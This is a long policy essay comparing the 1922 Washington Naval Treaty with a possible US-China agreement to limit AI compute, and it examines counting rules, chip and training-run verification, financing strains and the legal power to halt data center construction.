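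Tighter credit would have a similar effect, and lenders have begun to distinguish between borrowers. In late October, Microsoft sold bonds due in 2066 at an interest rate 1.05 percentage points above the US government's, while a comparable Alphabet bond was trading at about 1.33 points above. S&P kept Meta's credit rating at AA- but changed its outlook from stable to negative. Meta announced that it would raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and its chip suppliers Nvidia and AMD said they would buy a combined $4 billion of them. A loss of confidence would now spread further than when each company funded its own data centers, because insurers, pension funds and private lenders have also invested in them.

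State guarantees would bring the strain on governments closer to what battleships caused in 1921. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. If a government guaranteed such loans, it would owe money for data centers that customers did not want, and would have its own reason to stop the building.

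Subsidies could have the same result more gradually. American taxpayers already bear a small part of the cost, because a 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full price of equipment immediately and many states exempt data centers from sales tax. The cost would become much more visible if the federal government started paying for data centers directly, for instance to stay ahead of China after private investors lost interest.

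But governments rarely spend this much public money without arguing that the project is essential, and, as Hayes warned, they may come to believe it. A president who had rescued the data centers on national security grounds would find it awkward to offer to limit them in a deal with China a year later. The battleship programmes did not have this problem because the war that had justified them was over by the time the bills arrived.

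### Whether a crash would lead to a treaty

An AI crash would leave companies and governments eager to stop spending, which could help produce a compute limit. Costlow's reading of 1922, in which governments used a treaty to ratify cuts they had already decided on, supports this. But the three navies were all short of money at once, and each still had a building programme that could worry the others, whereas an AI crash might stop only one side's buildout.

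American construction depends on private investors, who could withdraw within months. Chinese construction depends more on the state, which could keep paying through a slump. If American investors withdrew, China would have little reason to sign a freeze, just as B had none in the worked example when A was not building. American companies publish their spending plans every quarter, and bond prices show daily how much investors trust them, so Beijing can judge how likely the buildout is to continue. If it expects investors to stop the construction soon, it has little reason to offer the United States concessions to stop it.

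If both countries stopped building for lack of money, each would already have what a freeze offered. The existing chips would remain, as fibre-optic cables did after the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) measures that boom at 1.2 per cent of American GDP at its peak in 2000. Its collapse helped to cause a mild recession, but later owners could buy the cables cheaply. A crash in AI would end the building without limiting how anyone used the chips, and it could similarly lower the price of renting compute and let some developers train larger models than before.

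A treaty signed during a slump could still be useful later. It would require little at first, because neither side would be planning to build much, but it would still apply when money became available again. The naval holiday worked partly this way. The American economy had recovered by 1923, but the treaty kept the United States from resuming its battleship programme for the rest of the decade. An AI treaty could do the same only if both governments expected a recovery and preferred not to restart the race when it came. The slump would make it easier for them to agree, but their reason for agreeing would have to be the danger of a future race, since they would already be saving the money without a treaty.

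## What a compute limit would count, and in what ratio

A deal to stop a buildout would have to set a compute limit for each country, and negotiators would first need to agree on a counting rule, a measure for comparing and capping what each side holds. In 1921–22 the three main naval powers agreed to limit capital ships by tonnage, in the ratio 5:5:3. Compute is harder to count, and the choice of measure could easily change the ratio by a factor of two.

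### Why tonnage worked

Capital ships were large, and Hughes's plan would have left the three main navies with only fifty between them. Shipyards built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspaper reporters could tell whether work was under way. Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the success of the naval limits largely to this visibility in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. British and American officials believed they could count a rival's battleships without sending inspectors, and the treaty provided for none.

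Between the wars, the powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Checking such limits would have required governments to let foreign inspectors into their factories and barracks.

Even tonnage took some negotiation. A warship weighs more with full fuel tanks, and American ships carried a lot of fuel to cross the Pacific. If fuel had counted, an American ship of a given tonnage would have been weaker than an Italian one built for the Mediterranean. The delegates therefore defined a "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. As Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) points out, no ship was ever in this condition, but the definition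 was a useful compromise.

Navies could still cheat a little. According to the site, a government could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by misreporting how deep a ship sat in the water, and Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violations. The United States listed two converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons when they displaced 36,000, by generously reading an allowance for extra protection. The powers could tolerate such violations because nobody could hide a whole extra battleship.

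### How existing strength became 5:5:3

Hughes wanted existing strength to determine each navy's allotment, but this left open how to count unfinished ships. The Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported from Washington on 19 November 1921 that the 5:5:3 ratio took partly built capital ships into account.

That choice made a large difference. The table applies four possible rules to the ships on Hughes's lists and gives the results in thousands of tons. The figures are rough because they use rounded totals for the ships each navy was to keep and count a ton of old ship as equal to a ton of new ship.

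| What counts | United States | Britain | Japan | Britain as share of US | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728 | 1,011 | 460 | 139% | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 728 | 1,011 | 494 | 139% | 68% |
| The same, plus half the tonnage of ships under construction | 1,037 | 1,011 | 621 | 97% | 60% |
| All ships on the lists at full tonnage | 1,346 | 1,183 | 749 | 88% | 56% |

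Giving half credit for ships under construction produces almost exactly 5:5:3. The half is only an assumption, because some of the American ships were much closer to completion than others. The table also shows that if only finished ships had counted, Britain would have kept a clear superiority and Japan could have claimed nearly the 70 per cent it wanted. The American building programme therefore raised the baseline from which Hughes calculated the American share, as well as giving him something to trade.

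A compute agreement based on each country's existing compute capacity would reward construction in the same way, so each country would have another reason to start data centers it expected to abandon.

### What "finished" was worth

Japan and the United States disagreed about whether the *Mutsu* was finished. Hughes had listed it among the ships under construction and said it had only been launched. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it, so it deserved the same treatment as the newest American battleship, which Hughes had spared. Schoolchildren had also given money to build the *Mutsu*, and the Japanese delegation feared that scrapping it would hurt public morale.

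Hughes had meant to leave each of the three navies one battleship of the newest type, so a second one would have given Japan an advantage in quality. The talks deadlocked over this on 30 November. According to Navy General Board, the delegates had by then accepted the 5:5:3 ratio in principle but disagreed on how to define it. Hughes, Katō and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, settled the matter in private meetings at Hughes's home.

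To let Japan keep one finished ship, the conference thus had to allow its rivals four new ones, two of them American battleships that were already over 90 per cent complete. The compromise raised the three navies' ceilings by 5 per cent but left the ratio unchanged.

Negotiators on compute would face a similar dispute over chips that had reached a data center but had no power, or that were installed but not yet switched on. A government could also rush a site into service before the date of the count. Choosing a past date would be simpler, if both sides had reliable records for it.

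### What Japan got for accepting 6 instead of 7

Japan's naval planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of either rival's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The Americans had read Japan's coded instructions and knew that its delegates would accept 60 per cent to save the conference. But Japan got the freeze on Pacific fortifications, which Article XIX of the treaty applied to the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not to Hawaii or Singapore.

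This made Japan's 60 per cent more valuable, because a fleet far from home needs somewhere safe to refuel and repair. If the lack of strong bases kept one-seventh of American tonnage out of the western Pacific, Japan's 315,000 tons would face 450,000 there instead of 525,000, a ratio of 70 per cent.

The exchange may have been less direct than later histories suggest. The Australian and New Zealand Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported on 14 December 1921 that Japan's acceptance of the ratio was "unconditional", accompanied only by a plea from Katō to keep the *Mutsu*. The correspondent may not have known about every understanding between the delegations. Whether or not Japan made the clause a formal condition, it signed a treaty that gave it a lower ratio but made its smaller fleet more effective near its own coast.

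### Counting chips

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that this approach does not suit AI. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the inputs to it, such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. It says arms control was not designed to count and cap such inputs. The objection is strong against a treaty that claimed to cap AI itself, but weaker against a cap on chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories. However, a chip cap would not limit the other inputs, just as the 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers.

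Negotiators could count chips in H100-equivalents, so that a faster chip counts for more than a slower one. They would have to agree on how to calculate the equivalence, as naval negotiators had to agree on how to measure a warship's displacement. Two chips may do the same number of calculations per second but differ in memory or in how quickly they exchange data with other chips, which affects how useful they are for training. Each government would want a high count of its own chips while negotiating the ratio and a low count once the cap applied.

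*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check the count. In one, inspectors visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology. In the other, servers around the world would exchange signals with each chip and work out roughly where it is from the delay in its replies, which limits how far away it can be. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

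Both methods depend on knowing about every chip, so the parties would also have to track new chips from the factory and find the ones already in use. A country could cheat by smuggling chips or failing to declare old ones. Scher and Thiergart still think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow.

### Counting power

Electricity is easier to observe from outside. A large data center needs a heavy power supply and cooling equipment, which are difficult to hide from satellites. An agreement could therefore cap the megawatts available to each country's AI data centers.

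But a site's power use is a poor guide to how much computing it does. Efficient chips do more computing per watt, so a power cap favours the country with better chips. Both countries could also increase their compute under the cap by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. A government could evade the cap by generating electricity on site or by placing chips in a factory that already used a lot of power.

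Power readings also reveal little about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power consumption to tell training from other work if a well-funded state were trying to deceive them. Power readings would probably be most useful for checking how many chips a site has declared, since inspectors could question any site that drew much more electricity than its declared chips needed.

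### Counting the size of training runs

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would limit training runs by size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

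The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. The draft would let people continue to use existing models, but it would restrict research into better algorithms because these let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. The paper proposing the draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it and that doing so would give up the American lead.

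To make the limits enforceable, the draft would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common training format, and might average half that in practice. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but about four years to reach 10^24.

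A cheat could evade this by linking many small groups of chips. Sixty groups of 16 chips would need only about 24 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if linking them lost no efficiency. Developers are getting better at training models across separate sites, so even small data centers may need monitoring.

Inspectors in a monitored data center need a way to verify that chips which could train a large model are doing something else. The operator could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run a sample to check that the register was accurate. If the register accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a secret training run. Another approach would limit the data connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it and a slower one to the outside, adequate for sending text to users but too slow for the constant data exchange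 needed to train a model across groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside a laboratory's staff, examined its hardware and questioned its employees could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This seems plausible for a company whose employees could report the run, but less certain for a state running a secret project with carefully selected staff.

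### Counting the share spent on research

Limits on training also miss the large amounts of compute that developers use to run experiments and generate data. A limit could instead apply to the share of compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. The simplest version appears in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that during a pause, governments could require companies to use all their compute for running models.

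Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could account for its compute:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, who started it and what code or data it involved.
2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
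4. An outside auditor checks the results.

In one example, a company that is slowing down spends 20 per cent of its compute on improving capabilities and 51 per cent on serving customers, while a company that is not slowing down spends 66 per cent on improving capabilities.

Classifying jobs is the hardest step. A job that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and Dean and Larsen count such jobs as capability research. A company could mislabel its research or do it on outside compute that never enters the log. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not withstand a determined effort to mislead, though they claim that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. But they designed the system for companies that publish their own figures, and a government that controlled both the company and its auditor could do much more to deceive a rival.

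A limit on the share of compute used for research also doesn't limit the total. A country that doubled its data centers and halved the share it used for research would do as much research as before. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research, which avoids this problem.

### What inspectors might learn

All four measures would require much more access than counting battleships did. Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for such access is the main reason arms control is rare. A country will accept limits only if it can detect cheating by its rival, but inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses in the inspected country that the inspecting country could exploit.

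Their model makes the problem precise. One country may secretly build weapons, and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that a cheater would lose. G is what a cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side includes λ because, in the model, everyone learns of a programme once it succeeds.

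With invented values of 10 for S, 30 for G, 1 for k and 20 per cent for λ, inspectors must have at least a 38 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme. If λ rises to 30 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 71 per cent. The inspected country also has a maximum chance of detection it will accept, because inspections beyond that point would reveal so much that the rival might prefer to break the agreement and use the information. If the rival's minimum is higher than this maximum, no deal is possible, even if both countries would be better off with limits.

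Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty worried that foreign inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq is a more extreme case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, partly because the United States was supporting plots against Saddam Hussein and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

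*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites did military or intelligence work. Better analysis increases this risk, because a rival could combine small disclosures with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it had better tools. Governments that feared this would share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead opponents of the agreement to demand more access.

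Engineers have several ideas for revealing less:

| Method | What the inspecting side learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that report their own location | Which region a chip is in | Someone might extract a chip's secret key |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a model together | Inspectors still need access to the building |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Whether the operator described them honestly | Both countries must trust the data center that does it |
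| A sealed processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is doing its declared work | The seal must withstand a hostile state |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They thought most of the other methods would need years of research, and suggested that more physical access could often substitute for missing technology. But relying on physical access would worsen the political problem, since Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse it.

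The INF Treaty offers some hope that compliance can be verified without exposing other secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not safely accept them at its own sites. The final treaty included intrusive inspections but gave inspectors access to missile production at only one facility. A sensor there could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Daley wants AI monitoring to work in a similar way, but considers this unproven against a hostile state.

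Technology also cannot settle how much doubt about compliance a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

### One stock of chips, several ratios

Once the parties had chosen a measure they could check, they would have to decide whose chips to count. A new example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Country A has 10 units of compute installed and 5 under construction. Country B has 2 units at home, rents 1 in a third country and has 1 under construction at home. B's chips use twice as much power as A's for the same work.

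| What counts | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips at home | 10 | 2 | 5:1 |
| Installed chips, including rented ones | 10 | 3 | 3.3:1 |
| The same, plus all construction | 15 | 4 | 3.75:1 |
| Power of installed chips at home | 10 | 4 | 2.5:1 |

These rules differ in what the two countries may do after they sign, but none changes what they have on the day they sign. If only chips at home count, B can rent more abroad without breaking the agreement, so A may regret insisting on 5:1. If rented chips count, B loses that freedom but gets a larger allowance. If construction counts, A can add 5 units and B only 1.

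The power rule favours B most in the long run. If B replaced its chips with ones as efficient as A's, it could run 4 units at home on the same electricity. A would still have 10 unless it also got better chips. A government that expected its chips to catch up would therefore prefer a cap on power, and its rival would prefer a cap on H100-equivalents.

The rule must also say which country's total includes the rented unit. If one of A's companies owned it and the agreement counted chips by owner, A would have 11 units and B 2, a ratio of 5.5:1. The 1922 treaty avoided most such problems because each navy owned its ships, and the treaty banned the powers from transferring warships to foreign navies.

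### What the United States and China have

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, which would be about 94 per cent of the two countries' total. This estimate may or may not include the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at a fifth of China's total. If it does, the United States has about 20 times as much compute as China has at home. If it doesn't, adding the rented compute to China's total lowers the ratio to about 13 to 1.

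China might also ask that the limit count the compute of America's allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If the United States planned its compute jointly with other democracies, China could reasonably object to a cap that covered only chips on American soil.

Any of these ratios would be far harder for China to accept than 5:3 was for Japan. Basing the ratio on existing strength was generous to Japan, which got 60 per cent of America's tonnage with an economy only 18 per cent as large. The same basis would give China about 6 per cent of America's compute, though its economy is well over half the size of America's. China also has reason to hope that it would do better in a long race than under such a limit, whereas Japan could expect to do worse in a race than under the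 treaty.

### What could compensate China for a lower ratio

Access to foreign compute is one concession that, like the Pacific clause, could make a small allowance more useful. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, to induce countries to join the agreement they propose. In the example, A could keep its 5:1 advantage in chips at home and guarantee B the use of the unit B rents. The United States could give such a guarantee through licences under its November rule.

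B would have to trust A not to withdraw the access later. Japan had less of this problem, because the United States only had to refrain from fortifying its islands, and new fortifications would have taken years to build. An offer of rented compute would be more convincing if the chips were in a country that neither side controlled.

The parties could also agree on one ratio for chips and a more equal one for research. By Dean and Larsen's figure for a company that is not slowing down, A would spend about 6.6 of its 10 units on research and B about 2 of its 3. An equal cap of 2 units would require a drastic cut from A and none from B, so A would surely refuse it. A cap of 2 units for A and 1 for B would make both slow down. A would keep most of its chips for paying customers, while B would accept a 5:1 ratio in chips at home in return for a 2:1 ratio in research.

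This resembles the bargain at Washington, since B would accept a low number in exchange for better terms on what mattered most to it. But it relies on the measure that is hardest to check. If Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent error is a share of all compute, A could hide 0.6 units of research among its 10, which is more than half of B's research allowance.

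## Whether a threat to finish and a promise to stop would be believed

A government that used data centers as a bargaining chip would threaten to let construction continue if its rival refused a compute limit, and promise to halt construction if the rival agreed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a government has to carry out a threat when it fails, but has to keep a promise when it succeeds, because the other side has then done its part. The rival will therefore ask whether the government would really want to finish building after a refusal and to stop after an agreement.

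The example of countries A and B shows why the rival must believe both the threat to finish and the promise to stop. In the original version, B gets 37.5 if both countries freeze, but only 23.1 if B freezes and A builds up to 10 units anyway. Without a deal, B gets 26.6 if A finishes its programme and 42.4 if A never does. The table shows how confident B must be in A's promise for signing to be worthwhile. The last column assumes that B pays A 3.9 in advance, the least A would accept for stopping.

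| Chance, in B's view, that A will finish without a deal | Confidence B needs in A's promise | The same, if B pays A 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 51% |
| 75% | 52% | 79% |
| 50% | 79% | No deal possible |
| 25% | No deal possible | No deal possible |

If B thinks A will probably run out of money or interest before finishing, no promise to stop will persuade B to sign. Even if B is certain that A will finish, B still needs some confidence that signing will stop A.

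### How far the American ships had advanced

Most of the fifteen new American ships were far below the 60 to 80 per cent completion that Hughes had cited for some of them. The six battleships of the South Dakota class were between 11 and 38 per cent complete when the navy suspended work in February 1922, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS South Dakota (BB 49)*. The six battlecruisers were at most about 35 per cent complete. Only the three remaining battleships, which were smaller, were well advanced.

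Ships less than two-fifths built made up about 84 per cent of the 618,000 tons that Hughes offered to give up. A threat to complete a nearly finished ship is easy to believe, but that applied to only a sixth of the tonnage. Congress would have had to provide most of the money to finish the rest.

### Whether Congress would have paid

In February 1921 the House of Representatives passed a naval bill that funded the 1916 programme but cut enlisted strength from 170,000 to 120,000, the Otago Daily Times reported. The Senate, however, had not voted on any provision of the naval bill before it by mid-May, because Borah and the Democrat William King were obstructing it (New Zealand Herald's *Naval Vote Blocked*, 1921). Borah complained that the navy wanted 20,000 more men than Britain's, despite Britain's scattered empire. The bill became law in July with Borah's request for a conference attached,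 so the same act paid for more construction and asked the president to negotiate limits on it.

According to one history, *Ship Building 1921-23*, Hughes decided to bargain away the rest of the programme because Congress was unlikely to fund it anyway. But a press cable from London that January had reported that an American cut was unlikely because so many Americans were out of work (Papers Past's *Naval Holiday Unlikely*).

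Harding responded to the doubts about Congress by making an offer that would strengthen the threat if it were refused. He told his navy secretary, Edwin Denby, that he wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to prove his sincerity and to guarantee support in Congress if other powers balked, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who dined with Harding before the conference, did not expect Britain or Japan to accept. The National Interest quotes him as saying that a refusal would place the responsibility for failure "where it will belong,—with them". Many Americans opposed the ships because they thought a negotiated limit was possible, and a public refusal of a generous offer would have removed that objection.

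### What London and Tokyo believed

On 2 March 1921 a member of the British parliament asked how many capital ships in each navy would reflect the lessons of the war if the powers completed their programmes. The Admiralty answered that in 1925 the United States would have eighteen, Japan eleven and Britain one (Hansard, 1921).

British ministers took the danger seriously. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, told colleagues in December 1920 that a naval race would put Britain "up against the greatest resources in the world". He also feared that the United States might respond to a race by demanding harsher repayment terms for Britain's war debts. According to Maurer and Maurer, the chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, had little doubt that the Americans would win, and Katō called it "a foregone conclusion" that Japan could not compete.

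These statements are mostly about what the United States could afford, not whether Congress would vote for it. Newspapers as far away as New Zealand reported the Senate's obstruction, so both governments must have known about it. They apparently decided not to rely on it. If they had relied on it and been wrong, they would have faced a much larger American fleet, whereas the treaty let them save money immediately.

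Britain may also have accepted limits partly because it had come to value battleships less. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, argues that historians have underestimated the British cabinet's loss of confidence in the battleship. On this account, American construction made it impossible for Britain to keep naval supremacy while limiting spending, but ministers found it easier to overrule the Admiralty because they no longer thought battleships decided wars at sea.

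Belief in the American threat faded later. Just before the 1927 Geneva conference, Admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with a naval race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". Congress had by then authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two, and the conference failed. In the 1930s Japan's naval leaders argued that American wealth would matter little if American politicians were unwilling to spend it. The United States did eventually build on a huge scale, but the treaties had lapsed by the time it began.

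### A promise the government could keep

The promise to stop was much easier to believe. The navy had ordered every ship on the American list and could cancel the orders. Four of the South Dakotas were in the navy's own yards, and the two in private yards had no other possible buyer. The plan Harding and Hughes presented would have barred the powers from acquiring warships abroad and letting their shipyards build capital ships for other countries.

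Other provisions made it harder to prepare a quick restart. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a replacement ship. No government could make parts of hulls, engines or guns before it had authorised the ship they were for, so a navy could not stockpile components while it was building no ships.

The United States also waited until the other powers were bound before scrapping the six unfinished South Dakotas. It suspended work in February 1922 but left the ships on the slipways, where the navy could have resumed building them if another power had failed to ratify the treaty. The treaty came into force in August 1923, and the United States sold the ships for scrap that October and November. It used some of the guns for coastal defence and some of the armour and boilers to modernise older battleships, but a future president who wanted the South Dakotas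 would have had to start again.

The freeze on Pacific fortifications was an even easier promise to keep. Hughes agreed to it because he thought Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. This reluctance to spend weakened the threat to build ships, but it also helped make both promises believable.

### Companies that need no vote in Congress

AI reverses this situation because private companies are paying for the data centers. Beijing does not need to believe that an American president is determined to finish the buildout, since the companies will try to finish it whatever the president wants. Carrying out the threat requires no public spending, a considerable advantage over Harding's threat.

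But the companies can face obstacles that a president cannot easily remove. Ferguson lists the electricity supply, the shortage of electricians and other skilled workers, the small number of advanced chip factories, and the difficulty of financing up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. Lenders have already become more selective. Ferguson also points to public opposition, citing the research group Data Center Watch, which counted at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. He expects a higher number for 2026 and mentions dozens of projects facing obstruction in Kentucky, Georgia and Texas.

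The $156 billion figure overstates the lost construction, because it includes projects that were only delayed, and a company that one county turns away may build in another. The breadth of the opposition could matter more in the long run. Ferguson cites polling in which 60 per cent of Trump's voters worry about how fast AI is developing.

The administration's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure and to stop states from obstructing a national strategy of "global AI dominance". However, states, counties and utilities make many of the decisions that determine whether a data center gets built.

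### The Texas pause

The most dramatic obstruction so far came in Texas, which had welcomed the industry. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the main state grid and paused approvals until it was complete. Requests for new connections had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centers. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) compares this with the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set less than two weeks earlier. More than 1,800 projects were seeking connections (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

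Much of this demand was probably speculative. To be included in the first planning study, most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt (Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). That comes to $10 million for a 200-megawatt campus, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates would cost $8.2 billion to build. A company could afford to hold places in the queue for several sites and build on only one. The queue is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Texas will add, and a worse one to how much the pause prevented.

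Companies may also have had ways around the order. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order might not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 counties outside the main grid. But it advises lenders to plan for open-ended delays, because nobody knew how long the audit would take.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still getting through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its electronic filing system and required paper forms, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

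On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter moratorium. Later that month, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and the agency resumed its reviews. The agency soon issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports. The grid operator is due to present its full findings on 10 December. Hinojosa takes office in January and has said she will halt projects until the legislature passes new rules.

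The suspension of environmental permits lasted about two months, too short to change China's expectations much. A long moratorium in Texas would matter more, although companies could move some projects to other states. Still, the episode suggests that voters could slow the buildout, much as Congress might have slowed the battleships.

Local opposition would also affect a negotiation differently from Congress's opposition in 1921. Harding could hope to overcome Congress's reluctance by showing that the rivals had refused a fair offer, but a Chinese refusal would do little to reassure Texans worried about their water supply and electricity bills. When a governor blocks a data center, Washington has one fewer project to trade, and China benefits from the delay without conceding anything.

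### What power Washington has to stop construction

The government only had to cancel its own orders to halt the battleships, but to halt data centers it would have to stop companies from building with their own money, and no federal law seems to have been written for that purpose. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a halt to data centers to fulfil a bargain with China would probably face a similar legal challenge.

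With Congress's support, the government could do a great deal to stop construction. In 1942 the US War Production Board closed gold mines it considered inessential to free miners and equipment for more important work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them no compensation. That ruling concerned a wartime order, and a court might be more sympathetic in peacetime to a company that had to abandon half-built data centers.

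States have some experience restricting data centers. A 2025 Texas law sets rules for new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, and requires utilities to cut off the non-critical ones when a power shortage forces the grid to disconnect customers. O'Donovan, in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*, describes this as an unprecedented remedy, which legislators adopted after more than 200 people died in a 2021 winter storm. The law shows that a legislature friendly to the industry can restrict data centers when it sees a danger. But the power to disconnect them applies only in emergencies, and a state would use it to protect its own residents, so the federal government could not count on it to fulfill a treaty.

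A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It would probably also need a separate law to bind private companies, because many treaties bind only governments until Congress acts. The law would have to cover what American companies build abroad, or they could move construction there. The naval powers closed a similar gap with rules on foreign shipyards.

A later president might withdraw from even a ratified treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. A law limiting construction would be more durable, since it could stay in force after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed it or a court struck it down. China would therefore have good reason to ask for legislation before it gave anything in return.

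The United States made its 1922 promise permanent by scrapping ships, but a halt to data center construction could be reversed. A company could store its chips, leave the building standing, and resume work if the treaty collapsed. Both governments might welcome that option at first, as the United States kept its unfinished hulls until the treaty was in force. But each would worry about how quickly the other could restart.

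### What Beijing could promise

China's government has much more control over its companies. It kept Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country without needing a legislature or a court to agree. If Xi decided to limit data centers, few Chinese executives would resist openly.

Some operators would still disobey. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which, like AI, uses warehouses full of specialised chips. Within months, researchers at Cambridge University estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining was again taking place in China, apparently in secret. The largest AI data centers would be much harder to hide, but the mining ban shows that the government can lose track of smaller ones even when it intends to enforce a ban.

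Beijing needs no one else's approval to make or break a promise to stop. If an American president allowed forbidden construction, the evidence would probably appear in company accounts, lawsuits and local newspapers. China has fewer such sources. In a related argument, Maurer and Maurer say that China has no free press or public opinion to restrain its nuclear buildup. The American promise would be harder to make but easier to check, so China would want proof that Washington had the legal power to stop American companies, while the United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centers.

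So far Beijing has not offered to stop building. Xi's proposals, including an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, concern access to AI. He has said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord has no legal force, so it doesn't show that Washington can bind the companies. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of self-policing.

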